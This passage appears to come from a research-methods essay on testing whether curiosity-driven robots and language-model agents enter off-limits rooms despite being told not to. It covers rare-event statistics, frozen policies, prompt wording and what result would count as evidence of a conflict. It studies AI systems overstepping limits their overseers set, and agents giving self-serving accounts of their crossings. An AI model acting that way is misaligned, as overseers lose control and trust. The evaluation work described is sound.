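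An even split is harder to interpret, because the robot may not know the rule, or it may know the rule and give it no weight. Researchers can test directly whether it knows the rule. If the robot learns from penalties, they can check whether its estimate of future penalties rises as it approaches the forbidden door. If it received the limit in words, they can ask it to mark the forbidden area on a map. They should ask a copy of the robot that takes no further part in the test, because the question could remind the robot of the rule.

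Researchers can also restate the rule to the robot more clearly. If the robot then stops entering the off-limits area, it probably had not understood the limit. If it keeps entering and can still mark the area correctly, it is disregarding the limit.

A robot can also know only part of the rule, like the one whose map put one end of the study in the garden. The record of where each crossing took place would show this. An average over all entries would make the robot look partly disobedient, even though it obeys all of the rule that it knows.

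The last check, as with the infants and the wand, is to lift the ban. If the robot still doesn't enter the room, it may never have been attracted to it.

### When hardly any robots cross

None of the 22 children in Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment crossed the limit, but the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. In general, if none of n independent subjects crosses a limit, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1% of robots would enter the off-limits study, researchers would need to test about 300 robots and see none enter.

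Simulation makes it practical to run this many trials, provided that the simulated doors and rooms are realistic enough. Researchers can also start each robot beside the forbidden door to give it more opportunities to go through. They should report these trials separately, because such trials show what the robot does at the door but not how often it would get there.

Recording near-crossings as well as crossings would provide more data. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes children aged four and a half who spent eight minutes alone near a forbidden shelf. The researchers counted touches of less than three seconds separately from longer ones. Robotics researchers could similarly record each time a robot stops at the door, touches the handle or points its camera through the gap. A rise in these events would be an early sign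 of attraction, though a robot may also stop at a door to check whether it is allowed in.

The time until a robot's first entry is more informative than whether it entered at all. If a robot hasn't entered by the end of a 100-hour trial, researchers should record its time as "more than 100 hours", because recording exactly 100 would understate how long it would stay out.

A short test can also miss entries that come late, as the two-room calculation showed. To avoid a long wait, researchers can load the robot's novelty estimate with a long history of the permitted rooms before the test begins, so that those rooms offer as little novelty as they would after years in the house.

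### Robots that no longer learn

To test a robot with a frozen policy, the manufacturer has to train one policy with the curiosity bonus and another without it, from the same starting point and with the same amount of experience, and freeze both before the test. It should repeat the training several times, because testing forty robots with identical weights shows only how one policy behaves in different situations, not how the bonus affects policies in general.

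To find out whether a robot with frozen weights responds to familiarity, researchers can run it with its memory intact and with its memory cleared every day. If the familiarity effect disappears when they clear the memory, the robot was using its record of past visits to choose where to go. Researchers should also test learning cost with and without the robot's stored maps or notes, because any skill it gains in the house can only come from them.

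Sometimes nobody can retrain the policy to remove its curiosity, just as psychologists can't remove curiosity from people. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* models each participant as a learner with two parallel systems. One estimates how much money each action will bring, and the other how much intrinsic reward. A weighted sum of the two estimates predicts what the person will do. The researchers tried novelty, surprise and information as the intrinsic reward, and novelty described people's behaviour most accurately.

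The same method could work on a frozen robot. Researchers would fit the models to its movements in the permitted rooms, then check which one best predicts its behaviour at the forbidden door. This would provide weaker evidence than retraining would, because a novelty model can fit the behaviour of a robot that has a different goal. For example, a robot that looks for missing books might prefer rooms it hasn't visited lately because the books are more likely to be there.

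A language-model agent's curiosity may come from a sentence in its instructions. Researchers can test this by comparing a prompt that includes "be curious" with one that has a neutral sentence of the same length. They should run each version many times, because the output varies between runs. If the agent keeps notes, some copies should start with blank notes. To test the effect of a curiosity bonus used in training, researchers would again need a second model trained without it.

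The limit will usually be an instruction too, so researchers should try several wordings and confirm that the instruction was still in the agent's context when the agent crossed the limit. If the program had dropped the instruction while shortening the context, the crossing would count as ignorance. Researchers should use the simulator's record of the agent's position to determine whether it entered the room. A second language model can help explain why the agent entered, but it might accept the agent's own account without checking it.

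### Results that would count for or against a conflict

Before running the test, researchers should write down which results would change their minds. The evidence for a conflict would be strong if curious robots knew the rule but still crossed more often than robots without the reward, and if no method of enforcement stopped them without a large loss of skill. A large learning deficit in the locked-room group would be particularly important, because it would mean that the robot needed something in the forbidden room to do well in the permitted ones.

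The opposite result would be a curious robot that learns much more than an incurious one, crosses no more often, and loses almost no skill by staying out. If one reward achieved this and others didn't, only some rewards would cause the conflict, and a designer could avoid it by choosing a different one. The robot would also have to visit the twin room often, because a robot that spends the whole test in front of a flickering television would stay out of the study too.

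Some results would support only part of the argument. If curious robots crossed more often than robots with no intrinsic reward, but entered the room no more often than the random movers when there was no limit, curiosity would be causing crossings mainly by making the robots travel. A barrier at the door would then be a better remedy than a new reward. If curious robots crossed often from the first day, and familiarity with the permitted rooms had no effect, refreshing those rooms wouldn't help. An empowerment reward could produce this pattern because it doesn't fall with familiarity.
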